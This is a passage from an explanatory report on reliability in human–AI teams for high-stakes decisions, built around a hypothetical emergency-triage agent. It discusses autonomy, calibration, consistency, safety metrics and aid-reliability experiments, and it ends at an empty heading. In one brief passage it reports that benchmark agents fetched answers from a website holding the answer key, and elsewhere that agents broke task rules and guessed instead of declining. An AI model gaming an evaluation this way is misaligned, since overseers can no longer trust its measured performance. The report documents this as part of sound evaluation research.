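# Reliability requirements for human–AI teams in high-stakes decisions

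## Human–AI teams and the decisions they share

A human–AI team consists of at least one person and at least one AI agent that share a goal, have different roles and depend on each other to some degree. People now work with such agents on medical, military and legal decisions, such as which treatment to give a patient, how to carry out a defensive operation, or whether a prisoner is likely to reoffend. The person usually makes the final decision, so its quality depends on both of them and on how the person uses the agent's output. Testing the agent alone therefore leaves much about the team's reliability unknown. Research on these teams grew out of older research on human crews (much of it military) and on automation in places such as cockpits and control rooms.

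### Agents and their autonomy

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal with some independence from its user. A program that reads a patient's record, finds that a blood result is missing, requests it and then proposes a treatment is an agent, while a formula that turns six measurements into a risk score is not. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* similarly defines agents as systems that sense their surroundings and act on them somewhat independently, calling on tools when a task requires it. The OECD reserves the term "agentic AI" for a set of coordinated agents that divide up a complex goal and pursue it over a long period with little supervision.

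Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has separately from how capable it is. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can do only arithmetic has a great deal if it runs in the background with nobody watching. Their scale has five levels, each named for the role left to the user. The hospital examples in the table are illustrations.

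| Level and user's role | Who does what | An agent in an emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | A nurse asks it to summarise a record |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over any task | It reads the record while the nurse examines the patient |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks the user for advice | It ranks the queue and asks a doctor about unclear cases |
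| 4. Approver | The agent works alone unless it is stuck or needs a signature | It proposes a priority, and a doctor signs or refuses |
| 5. Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read the log and switch it off | It orders the queue by itself |

Describing an agent by a single level of autonomy can mislead, because it may be free to do one thing and not another. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes whom an agent is autonomous from and what it is autonomous to do. Space hardware that enters a safe mode when it detects a fault has high autonomy in protecting itself but may have none in anything else. Similarly, a hospital agent may be able to read any record without being asked but unable to move any patient in the queue.

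### Teams, tools and supervision

A soldier depends on a rifle, a helmet and a map, but the National Academies committee does not count the soldier and this equipment as a team, because the equipment has no interdependent capabilities and no shared understanding of the task. The committee also excludes a group of people who report separately to an officer and receive separate orders.

The missing element in both cases is interdependence. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) defines it as the complementary relationships that parties rely on to manage their dependencies in a joint activity. Some dependencies are hard, meaning that the work cannot go ahead without them. For example, a robot that can lift 50 pounds needs help with anything heavier. Others are soft, meaning that they help the work go better but don't make up for anyone's incapacity, as when a colleague mentions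 that it has started to rain or that she is running late. In the experience of Johnson and colleagues, how well teams handle soft dependencies often separates the great ones from the good.

Engineers call it supervisory control when a person sets a machine's goals, watches whether it is running normally and steps in when it is not. A supervisor contributes mainly in exceptional cases, while a team member also takes part in ordinary ones. Chiou and Lee note in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* that research on supervisory control has usually measured how well the operator detects signals.

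Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 54 experiments and found the published definitions of human-AI teams too abstract to tell an AI teammate from an AI tool. One prominent definition, by O'Neill and colleagues, also requires the humans to recognise the machine as a member of the team, according to *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*. The same software doing the same job could then be a teammate on the day shift and a tool on the night shift if the two groups of staff thought of it differently. A definition based on goals, roles and dependence avoids this problem, but it also counts some modest arrangements as teams, including ones where the agent only makes recommendations.

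### Observability, predictability and directability

People who work together need to know what their colleagues are doing and to have some influence over it. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) called for the same two properties in machine teammates, naming them observability and directability. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, added that people and agents must be predictable to each other. Johnson and colleagues later built a design method around these three properties.

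Observability means that an agent shows others the relevant parts of its status and what it knows about the task, the team and the surroundings. For example, it might display that a patient's blood pressure reading is two hours old. Predictability means that an agent acts regularly enough for others to rely on its actions when planning their own. A nurse might be able to predict, for instance, how the agent will rate an elderly man with chest pain. Directability means that others can change what the agent does, either with a command or with something milder, such as a suggestion or a warning. During an outbreak, a department might instruct its agent to treat every high fever as urgent. In the original account, all three properties apply in both directions, so the agent should also be able to observe its human colleagues, anticipate their actions and alert them.

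Klein and colleagues describe an aviation example in which automation compensates for uneven lift when ice forms on a wing but gives the crew no sign of it. The pilots may notice the problem only when the automation is close to the limit of what it can correct, and then take over late or unprepared. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, which tends to go off too early or too late.

More of each property is not always better. Too much information can be as harmful as too little, and Johnson and colleagues tell designers to aim for a sufficient amount. These properties can also conflict with other things people want from an agent. Klein and colleagues point out that an agent that adapts to its user's habits may become harder to predict.

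An agent can have all three properties without interpretability, the degree to which people can understand how it reaches its outputs. A pilot can read an autopilot's settings, foresee its next turn and disconnect it without knowing how the software works. Researchers disagree on whether the three properties would be enough for a moral decision.

### High-stakes and morally loaded decisions

A decision is high-stakes if errors can cause severe or irreversible harm. A decision is morally loaded if making it requires weighing harms, fairness or duties, so that competent people may disagree about the right answer. Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023), in *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, similarly describe moral decisions as those about matters such as harm and fairness, which often involve competing values in ambiguous situations.

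A decision can be high-stakes without being morally loaded. For example, a 12-kilogram child who needs a drug at 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight should get 180 milligrams. A misplaced decimal point would make the dose 1,800 milligrams, which for some drugs would be fatal. Yet the calculation has one right answer that any two pharmacists will agree on, so a hospital can count an agent's mistakes by checking its doses against the correct ones.

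Suppose two patients match one donated kidney. One is 30 and would probably gain many more years of life from the transplant. The other is 62, has waited four years longer and will soon be too ill for surgery. Two doctors may agree on every medical fact and still choose differently, because they give different weight to the years gained, the time waited and the urgency. As with the drug, an error could be fatal, but there is no correct answer to check the choice against. The agent's survival forecast can be wrong, so a hospital could test it as it tests the doses, but even a perfect forecast would not settle who should get the kidney.

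Some morally loaded decisions have low stakes. For example, deciding who gets the last appointment before a holiday raises a question of fairness, but a poor choice does little harm. Vijayaraghavan and Badea treat every decision that needs moral consideration as potentially high-stakes. This is cautious, but it puts allocating an appointment in the same category as allocating a donor kidney.

### The dispute over the word "team"

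Nearly everyone in this field holds that the human should be in charge and should be legally and morally responsible for the outcome. Critics doubt that the word "team" suits such an unequal relationship. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the disagreement to the early 1960s, when J. C. R. Licklider wrote of a symbiosis in which the computer is a kind of colleague, and Douglas Engelbart wrote of augmenting the human intellect with a tool under human control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman sides with Engelbart. He prefers terms such as "supertool" and "active appliance" because they make it clearer that the machine serves the person's goals, while "teammate" raises expectations that designers may not be able to meet. In *Can AI Make the Team*, published in Communications of the ACM, Oren Etzioni, an emeritus professor at the University of Washington, objects that calling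 AI a partner mistakenly anthropomorphises it.

The National Academies committee considered Shneiderman's argument and kept the word. It noted that military teams have long included animals, and that nobody assumes a search dog has the same authority or duties as its human colleagues. The committee conceded that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of what an effective teammate needs, but it wanted the term because it directs designers to coordination and mutual support, which a list of the machine's own capabilities leaves out. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* also denies that the word implies human-like agency, and treats it as a reason to settle who has authority over what. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes another model, in which humans are "handlers" who must use judgment and care with systems that can act on their own.

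Both camps leave the human in charge, so much of their disagreement is about vocabulary. Evidence on whether the vocabulary changes how people behave is limited. In *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), designers and developers reported unease about language models as teammates. One said that once the system feels like a collaborator, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". They were less uneasy about using the models for brainstorming, where a person would judge the results anyway.

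*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), which reports four studies with 1,801 participants, suggests the opposite. When a team made a morally serious mistake and responsibility was unclear, participants assigned more responsibility to the human if the partner was an AI than if the partner was another human. The studies compared AI partners with human partners, so they don't show whether participants would have judged differently if the AI had been called a "tool" instead of a "teammate".

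An experiment by Wiles and her research team, reported in the magazine SUCCESS, came closer to testing the effect of the label. They gave 1,261 managers and executives 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors, and later counted 813 of the responses as reliable. Depending on their group, participants read that the documents came from an unnamed AI tool, a human colleague named Alex, or an AI team member named Alex-3. Differences across the whole sample were small, but managers whose companies already treat AI as an "employee" monitored the work of Alex-3 16% less intensively than that of the unnamed tool. This result comes from a subgroup, and companies that talk about AI employees may also differ from others in other ways. It is still a reason for a hospital to be careful about what it calls an AI agent.

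### A running example: triage

In a hypothetical emergency department, an AI agent helps with triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. It reads each new patient's record and vital signs, requests any missing information, and recommends one of two labels, "urgent" or "can wait". A clinician sees the patient and accepts or overrides the recommendation before any label takes effect. The clinician and the agent have a common goal but different roles. They depend on each other because the clinician doesn't have time to read every record in full and the agent can't see that a patient has turned grey.

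In 18 of the 54 experiments that Hughes and Habli reviewed, the human's job was to accept or reject a recommendation and make the final decision. A clinician in this role is an approver on Feng and colleagues' scale, but they think the approver's role suits large numbers of lower-stakes decisions. For high-stakes expert work, they recommend the operator's role, in which the user is in charge throughout. They worry, among other things, that approvers may lose interest and approve whatever they are given.

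Suppose, using figures invented for easy arithmetic, that the agent working alone would mislabel 100 of 1,000 patients (10%) and the clinician working alone would mislabel 120 (12%). These rates count all errors equally, although leaving a patient with a heart attack in the waiting room is far worse than rushing through one with a sprained ankle. Most of these cases resemble the drug dose example, because the patient's later course will usually show whether the label was right. Choosing between two urgent patients when only one bed is free is closer to the kidney example. The error rate of the agent and clinician together depends on whether they mislabel the same patients and when the clinician overrides the agent, so neither percentage gives it.

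## What it means for an agent to be reliable

The hospital can't tell from the triage agent's average error rate of 10% whether the agent would give the same patient the same label twice, whether a misspelt note would change the label, whether the agent gives any warning before a mistake, or how much harm its mistakes do. Two agents with the same error rate can differ in all of these respects, which engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power treat as part of reliability.

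### Failure, operating conditions and evidence

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated operating conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply this definition to AI in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* and argue that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. The claim "the agent is 90% reliable" includes none of these. A hospital could defend the more specific claim that, from March to May, the agent's label matched the verdict of a later case review for 900 of 1,000 adult patients whose vital signs a nurse had entered.

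Operating conditions include the users, the inputs, the tools and the rest of the software around the model. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses unfamiliar puzzle environments, with the benchmark's standard harness (the software that passes tasks to a model and carries out its actions) and 99.9% with a proprietary one. A hospital that replaces its record system may likewise end up with a better or worse agent even though the model hasn't changed. Pan and colleagues warn that evidence from an earlier configuration may no longer be valid, so the hospital would have to retest whatever the change affects.

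Evidence of an agent's reliability must also account for how much the agent was used. Pan and colleagues analysed reports from companies that tested self-driving cars on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo reported 224 disengagements, meaning exits from autonomous mode, and Zoox only 58. But Waymo's cars drove much further. Waymo had 0.083 disengagements per 1,000 miles, while Zoox had 0.593, about seven times Waymo's rate. Similarly, a hospital that counted complaints about its agent without counting patients could misjudge how reliable the agent was.

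Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, doubt that the classical definition can yet apply in full to agents built on language models. Such an agent can reach a correct result in an unsafe way, nobody can list in advance all the web pages and instructions it will encounter, and its surroundings keep changing. They therefore measure several aspects of an agent's behaviour and leave the formal definition for later. Their doubt applies most to general-purpose assistants. An agent that reads one hospital's records and chooses between two labels has a much narrower job, so its owner can describe its operating conditions more fully. Defining failure is harder, especially for decisions on which competent people disagree.

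### Lucky answers and justified referrals

Pan and colleagues count unacceptable processes as failures, as well as wrong results. An agent has failed if it labels a patient correctly after opening other patients' files without permission, or if it gives the right answer after inventing a premise.

The second rule is needed because an agent that is right by luck in one case may be wrong in the next. Suppose the triage agent labels a man with chest pain "urgent" only because his record contains a letter from a cardiology clinic. The label is right, but the next man with the same pain may have no such letter. Anyone who counted the first case as a success would overestimate how well the agent will do with other patients.

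Rabanser's team found a cruder example when they audited their own tests. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public dashboard, describes many cases in which an agent went straight to a website that held the benchmark's answers. The agent's answers were correct, but they didn't show that it could do the task. The team has since blocked the common sites.

Judging reasoning is harder than judging answers. A language model can write a fluent justification that had no part in producing its conclusion, so a justification that looks sound doesn't prove that the process was. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against treating a check of the written reasoning as certification. An assessor can still check some things from outside, such as whether a blood result the agent cites is in the record.

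Pan and colleagues also count it as reliable behavior when an agent detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and hands the case to a human instead of finishing the task. The referral has to be justified, because an agent that referred every patient would never mislabel anyone but would be useless.

Suppose the triage agent refers 150 of its 1,000 patients to the clinician without a recommendation, and these include 60 of the 100 it would have mislabelled. It then mislabels 40 of the remaining 850, or 4.7%. But the clinician has to assess 150 patients unaided, including 90 the agent would have labelled correctly. A reliability claim should therefore include both the error rate and the number of referrals.

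### Four dimensions and a test of 15 models

Specialists define "reliability" in different ways. *Insights from Multidisciplinary Research on Assessment of AI Systems* (Mesmer, Menon and colleagues) collected 197 articles that define the term and found two main kinds of definition. Some concern performance, such as the probability of working without failure, and others concern consistency, such as the likelihood of getting the same result again. Engineers tended to define reliability as performance and psychologists as consistency, but both kinds of definition appeared within engineering. A hospital that asks for a reliable agent and a developer who promises one may therefore mean different things.

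Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They chose these because the same concerns recur in the standards of aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and other industries where failures can kill. They measure these dimensions separately from accuracy, the average rate of success.

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions that require an assistant to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. The team used 165 of them. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers and changes their bookings in a database. The team used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

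Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. Further runs used reworded instructions, faulty tools and altered data formats. Where a model allowed it, the team turned off randomness in its word choice, so any remaining variation had other causes, such as tiny rounding differences that vary with server load. Neither benchmark contains medical, military or legal decisions, and each agent ran in only one harness per benchmark.

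### Consistency

A reactor's protection system must respond identically every time conditions call for a shutdown, as AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper* points out in a plain-language account of the study. For agents, Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency, which is high if repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail:

Outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of attempts at task t that succeed. A task contributes 1 to the sum if every attempt has the same outcome, and 0 if half succeed and half fail. With five attempts, a 4–1 split contributes 0.36 and a 3–2 split contributes 0.04. The team's original formula gave a task 0 whenever any outcomes differed, and they corrected it after four readers pointed out the mistake.

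Two agents can both succeed 80% of the time but differ in consistency. A steady agent always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 20. An erratic agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, independently on each attempt.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Tasks on which all five attempts succeed | 80% | about 33% |
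| Tasks on which at least one of five succeeds | 80% | more than 99.9% |

The 33% is 0.8 to the fifth power. The erratic agent's 0.36 is its score over a very large number of attempts. With only five attempts per task, the agent would get the same result on all five for some tasks by chance, and its measured score would average about 0.49.

A department that learns which 20 kinds of case the steady agent gets wrong can send those cases directly to a clinician. It can't draw up such a list for the erratic agent, because whether that agent recognises a particular heart attack depends partly on chance.

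Measured outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87 across the 15 agents. Rabanser and colleagues call this low, but the best agents were still much more consistent than the erratic agent. The most accurate agent succeeded 80% of the time and scored 0.85 for consistency. That score means its five attempts at each task disagreed on roughly a fifth of the tasks, which would still be a lot in an emergency department.

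Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task. From one attempt to the next, agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order. The amount of computation they used also varied widely, especially on GAIA. These differences matter less than a changed label, but they make an agent harder to audit and budget for. Variety may even be an advantage in a brainstorming tool.

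### Robustness

An agent is robust if it keeps working when conditions are not ideal. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. If an agent's success rate drops from 80% to 72% when users phrase their requests differently, its robustness to rewording is 0.9.

To vary the wording of instructions, the researchers had another model rewrite each one five times the way people really type, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments but no change of meaning. To vary the environment, they renamed data fields and changed date and time formats. To simulate faults, they made tools time out or return errors.

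Most agents handled the faults and the new formats well. Eight of the 15 scored 1.00 for tool faults after rounding. Rewording affected them more, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, perhaps because even a misread request leads to one of a few possible actions. Several models did much worse on GAIA, where a slightly different reading can start a completely different web search.

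Agents handled broken tools better than casual typing, but the fault test was fairly mild. The team introduced a fault into 20% of tool calls, and each faulty call had up to three chances to recover, with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. About 10% of the faults would remain after all three, or roughly one call in 50. The team also notes that its changes to the environment cover only some of those that agents meet in practice. A nurse's typing "SOB" for shortness of breath is closer to the casual-typing test, on which agents did worse.

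### Predictability

Teamwork researchers call an agent predictable if its colleagues can anticipate its actions. Rabanser and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean that an agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. To measure the error, they sort tasks into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate:

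Calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

N is the number of tasks, nₖ the number in group k, aₖ the group's success rate and cₖ its average confidence. If an agent assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 tasks and succeeds on 55 of them, the error for that group is 0.35.

Good calibration alone isn't enough. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and says "80%" every time has no calibration error, but a clinician can't use its confidence to decide which patients to look at more closely. For that, the agent needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. The Brier score takes account of both:

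Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

In this formula, cᵢ is the confidence on task i, and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. The agent that always says "80%" has a Brier score of 0.16. Suppose another agent also succeeds 80% of the time but says "95%" when it is right and "30%" when it is wrong. Its calibration error is 0.10, which is worse, but its Brier score is 0.02, which is much better. Most clinicians would prefer the second agent, because its doubts point to the right patients. (Rabanser and colleagues subtract both measures from 1, so that higher is better.)

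Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, although most agents were still severely overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination has improved less, rising on τ-bench but stagnating on GAIA, where it declined in some of the newest models. Overall discrimination ranged from 0.54 to 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A hospital that plans to have a clinician check only the cases its agent is unsure about should therefore test the agent's discrimination first.

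The agents looked better calibrated after the team removed the faulty τ-bench tasks. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently solves a task is scored as having failed, so it looks overconfident. This explains part of the apparent overconfidence on the full benchmark.

### Safety

The safety dimension concerns harm done by failures, in particular how often an agent breaks the rules of its task and how serious the consequences are. It doesn't cover deliberate attacks or whether the agent has good values. On τ-bench, for example, the rules forbid an agent to refund the wrong amount or to open an account without checking the customer's identity. The formula multiplies frequency by severity, as engineers usually do when they calculate risk:

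Safety score = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

A language model, GPT-4o, judged whether a violation had occurred and how severe it was. Low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1.

Recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones. The least accurate agent broke a rule in about a third of tasks, and the most accurate in about 1%. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, and severe violations were rare.

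In this scheme, overall reliability is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would have a safety score of 0.99, which would raise its average. They treat safety as a constraint that an agent must satisfy whatever its other scores, much as aviation sets separate numerical targets for catastrophic failures.

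The safety score can also hide severe failures. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks scores 1 − (0.04 × 0.25) = 0.99, the same as an agent with the most severe violations in 1% of tasks. The designers chose the severity weights by judgment, and a four-to-one ratio between the worst and mildest violations is far too small for triage, where the mildest might be an unnecessary blood test and the worst a death. A hospital would need its own weights and should count severe failures separately.

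### Overall results and newer models

Overall reliability ranged from 0.69 to 0.87, and accuracy from 17% to 80%. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability, most of them on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

The two ranges aren't directly comparable, however, because nearly all the agents did well on robustness, which leaves little room for improvement in a third of the reliability score. The results for discrimination and rewording are better evidence of a lag, because the agents had plenty of room to improve on those measures and often didn't.

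The study doesn't cover models released after May 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 series. GPT-6.2 Astra has, however, been tested with repeated attempts on AA-AnalystAgent, a benchmark of 80 questions about real spreadsheets and reports from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A model gets credit for a question only if it succeeds on all five attempts, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so on 50 questions (62.5%).

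Given that figure, the model's average success rate could be anywhere from 62.5% to 92.5%. It would be 62.5% if the model failed every attempt at the other 30 questions, and 92.5% if it succeeded on four out of five attempts at each of them. A buyer would want to know both the average and the all-five rate, since a model at the top of this range is much more capable than one at the bottom but less consistent.

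### Guessing

An agent can't make a justified referral if it guesses whenever it lacks an answer. Artificial Analysis measures this tendency with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and declines 20. Its hallucination rate is 50%, because it answered wrongly on 20 of the 40 questions it didn't get right. The share of its answers that are wrong is 25%, or 20 out of 80.

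In November 2025, the rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 88%, although it was the most accurate of the 40 models that Artificial Analysis tested (The Decoder, *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*). In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The table adds the firm's results from late October and November.

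| Model | Hallucination rate | Result from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 51% | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | November 2026 |

The leading models now differ greatly in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. A clinician whose model guesses half the time in such cases has to check facts that a more reticent model would have left blank. But a low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The test questions are also factual and involve no patients, so a hospital would have to measure the rate again for its own agent and cases.

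### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that improving capability would make separate work on reliability unnecessary only if agents became perfect, and that agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks. A perfect agent would always succeed, so it would also be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim complete confidence every time.

For consistency, the objection is stronger than their reply suggests, because a highly accurate agent has to be fairly consistent. An agent with an average success rate of *a* can't have an outcome consistency below (2*a* − 1)², which is 0.36 at a success rate of 80%, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%.

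A high success rate does not guarantee the other dimensions of reliability. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on carefully written instructions may do much worse on hurried ones. It may report 99% confidence in every case, which doesn't help anyone tell which cases it will get wrong. Its failures may be minor, or they may all be as serious as a missed heart attack.

Some kinds of reliability can also lag behind capability. The most accurate agent in Rabanser and colleagues' study tied for the lowest discrimination score, 0.54. GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on several professional tasks, but its hallucination rate was 59%, up from 51%. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), Zvi described GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what its user wanted. That is one commentator's impression, but a user of such a model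 could get excellent work on the wrong task. Safety is a partial exception, since the more capable models in Rabanser and colleagues' study also broke fewer rules.

### Agents that are consistently wrong

An agent that labels every patient "can wait" is perfectly consistent but would soon cause a death. The study's least accurate agent is a milder case, succeeding on only 17% of tasks. Because it mostly failed the same tasks every time, its outcome consistency was 0.80, higher than that of an agent that succeeded on 71%.

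This is a good reason never to use consistency as a substitute for accuracy, and Rabanser and colleagues don't propose to. They value consistency because people can find and fix a repeated failure more easily than a random one, but somebody still has to find it. If the triage agent always underrates chest pain in women, and nobody compares its labels with what later happened to the patients, it will keep harming women. Running it again won't help, because it will give the same wrong label.

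Random errors are sometimes easier to deal with than consistent ones. Suppose the erratic agent in the table has to label each patient "urgent" or "can wait". If the hospital runs it five times per patient and takes the majority label, its success rate rises from 80% to about 94%. The steady agent stays at 80% however often the hospital runs it. This method works only if the errors are independent and the agent only recommends a label. A majority vote comes too late if the agent has already paid a refund or ordered a drug.

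## How human–AI teams are studied

Researchers have to watch people work with an agent to find out, for example, what a clinician will do when a triage agent labels a heart attack "can wait". They mostly do this in laboratories and simulations, where mistakes hurt nobody and the experimenters can decide when the agent goes wrong.

### Experiments that set the agent's reliability

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports two experiments with an alert that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. In the first, twelve student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a rectangle, a stand-in for flying the plane, while watching a small traffic display in the corner of the screen. A new aircraft appeared every 10 seconds, and the pilots had to click on any that would come within 3 miles. The alert helped them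 spot these conflicts, but they knew it was imperfect and could check the display themselves.

The basic alert, which either sounded or stayed silent, was wrong for 20 of every 80 aircraft, making it 75% reliable. It missed 10 conflicts and raised 10 false alarms in the first experiment, and missed 4 and raised 16 in the second. With more false alarms, pilots responded less readily to the alert, but they judged conflicts more accurately and steered better. They probably steered better in part because they could trust the alert's silence and spend less time watching the display. Two aids with the same overall reliability can thus affect a team differently. For example, a triage agent that mostly errs by calling patients urgent will change a clinician's habits differently from one that mostly errs by telling patients to wait.

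Wickens and Dixon combined many experiments of this kind in a synthesis published the same year, which people often cite for the finding that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than no aid. *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), explains where the number came from. Wickens and Dixon took 16 studies containing 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people without one. They scored a comparison 1 if the aid made a statistically significant improvement, −1 if it did significant harm and 0 otherwise, with a few scores of 2 or −2 where studies had tested several levels of reliability. A straight line fitted to these scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

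This scoring discards a lot of information, because a large effect in a small study may count as 0 and a tiny effect in a huge study as 1. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with effect sizes, which divide the difference between the two averages by the spread of the results. They kept nine of the original studies, added three and got this line from 34 comparisons:

Effect of the aid = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

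The effect is zero at a reliability of 65%, close to the original figure. But when Rein and colleagues resampled their data a million times to see how much this estimate depended on particular results, the 95% interval ran from 39%, which is worse than random guessing on a yes-or-no question, to 72%.

The threshold also rests on very few studies. All nine comparisons in which the aid made performance worse came from two studies by one research group, with very similar tasks. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have calculated a threshold. Results varied widely even at similar levels of reliability. Aids that were 67% reliable helped people greatly in an artificial visual search and made almost no difference to certified air traffic controllers, while aids that were 64% reliable made people worse at operating drones.

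Measured reliability also depends on which cases are counted. Rein and colleagues wanted a threshold for judging a program that warns controllers of possible collisions. The program did well if they counted many aircraft pairs that it had correctly ignored, and failed if they counted none. The same problem could arise in triage, where an agent that labelled every patient "can wait" would be right 90% of the time if only one in ten were urgent.

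The evidence supports the general idea that better aids tend to help more and that poor ones can do harm, but it does not justify a hospital's approving an agent for scoring above 70%. Wickens and Dixon also included only experiments in which people could see all the information the aid used, whereas the clinician has no time to read every record in full.

An alternative is to compare a team's results on cases the AI gets right with its results on those it gets wrong. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes such a test with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed 10 historical intensive care cases and rated their concern about the patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with annotations on the patient's vital signs, or with both.

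Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when the predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. Nurses working alone easily handled some of the cases the algorithm struggled with, yet they misjudged these patients after seeing a misleading prediction. An average over all cases would hide these errors. The percentages are based on ratings of concern, so they don't show how many real patients would have been harmed, but they do suggest that any trial a hospital runs with its staff should include many cases the agent is known to get wrong.

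### Simulated missions

Rating one case at a time shows little about coordination, such as whether team members pass on warnings or ask for help. To study coordination, researchers use synthetic task environments, simulations that reproduce the demands of a job such as operating a drone or commanding a defence. The team carries out a mission lasting minutes or hours while the software records what each member does and says.

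In Wizard of Oz studies, a hidden person plays the agent while the participants believe they are dealing with software. This lets researchers test an agent that nobody can build yet and control exactly when it makes a mistake. However, the hidden person may understand a vague message or notice that a teammate is confused when the eventual software would not. Language models can now play many of these roles, though their mistakes are harder to plan than a person's.

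McNeese and colleagues (2018), cited by the National Academies committee, found that their AI teammate volunteered less information than human teammates did. Over time the humans also volunteered less, and the team's coordination suffered. A hidden person playing the AI could have prevented this problem by volunteering information out of habit.

In *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues asked researchers what they wanted from a simulation that the company Sonalysts was planning. Eleven took part and eight finished the survey. Some wanted to adjust the agent's reliability, transparency or decision-making authority. Six described difficulty transcribing team conversations and categorising what people said. According to the National Academies committee, this laborious work helps explain why researchers more often analyse who talks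 to whom than what they say. An analysis of who talks to whom would not show, for example, whether a clinician and an agent who exchanged many messages ever mentioned a missing blood test.

### Moral scenarios with professionals

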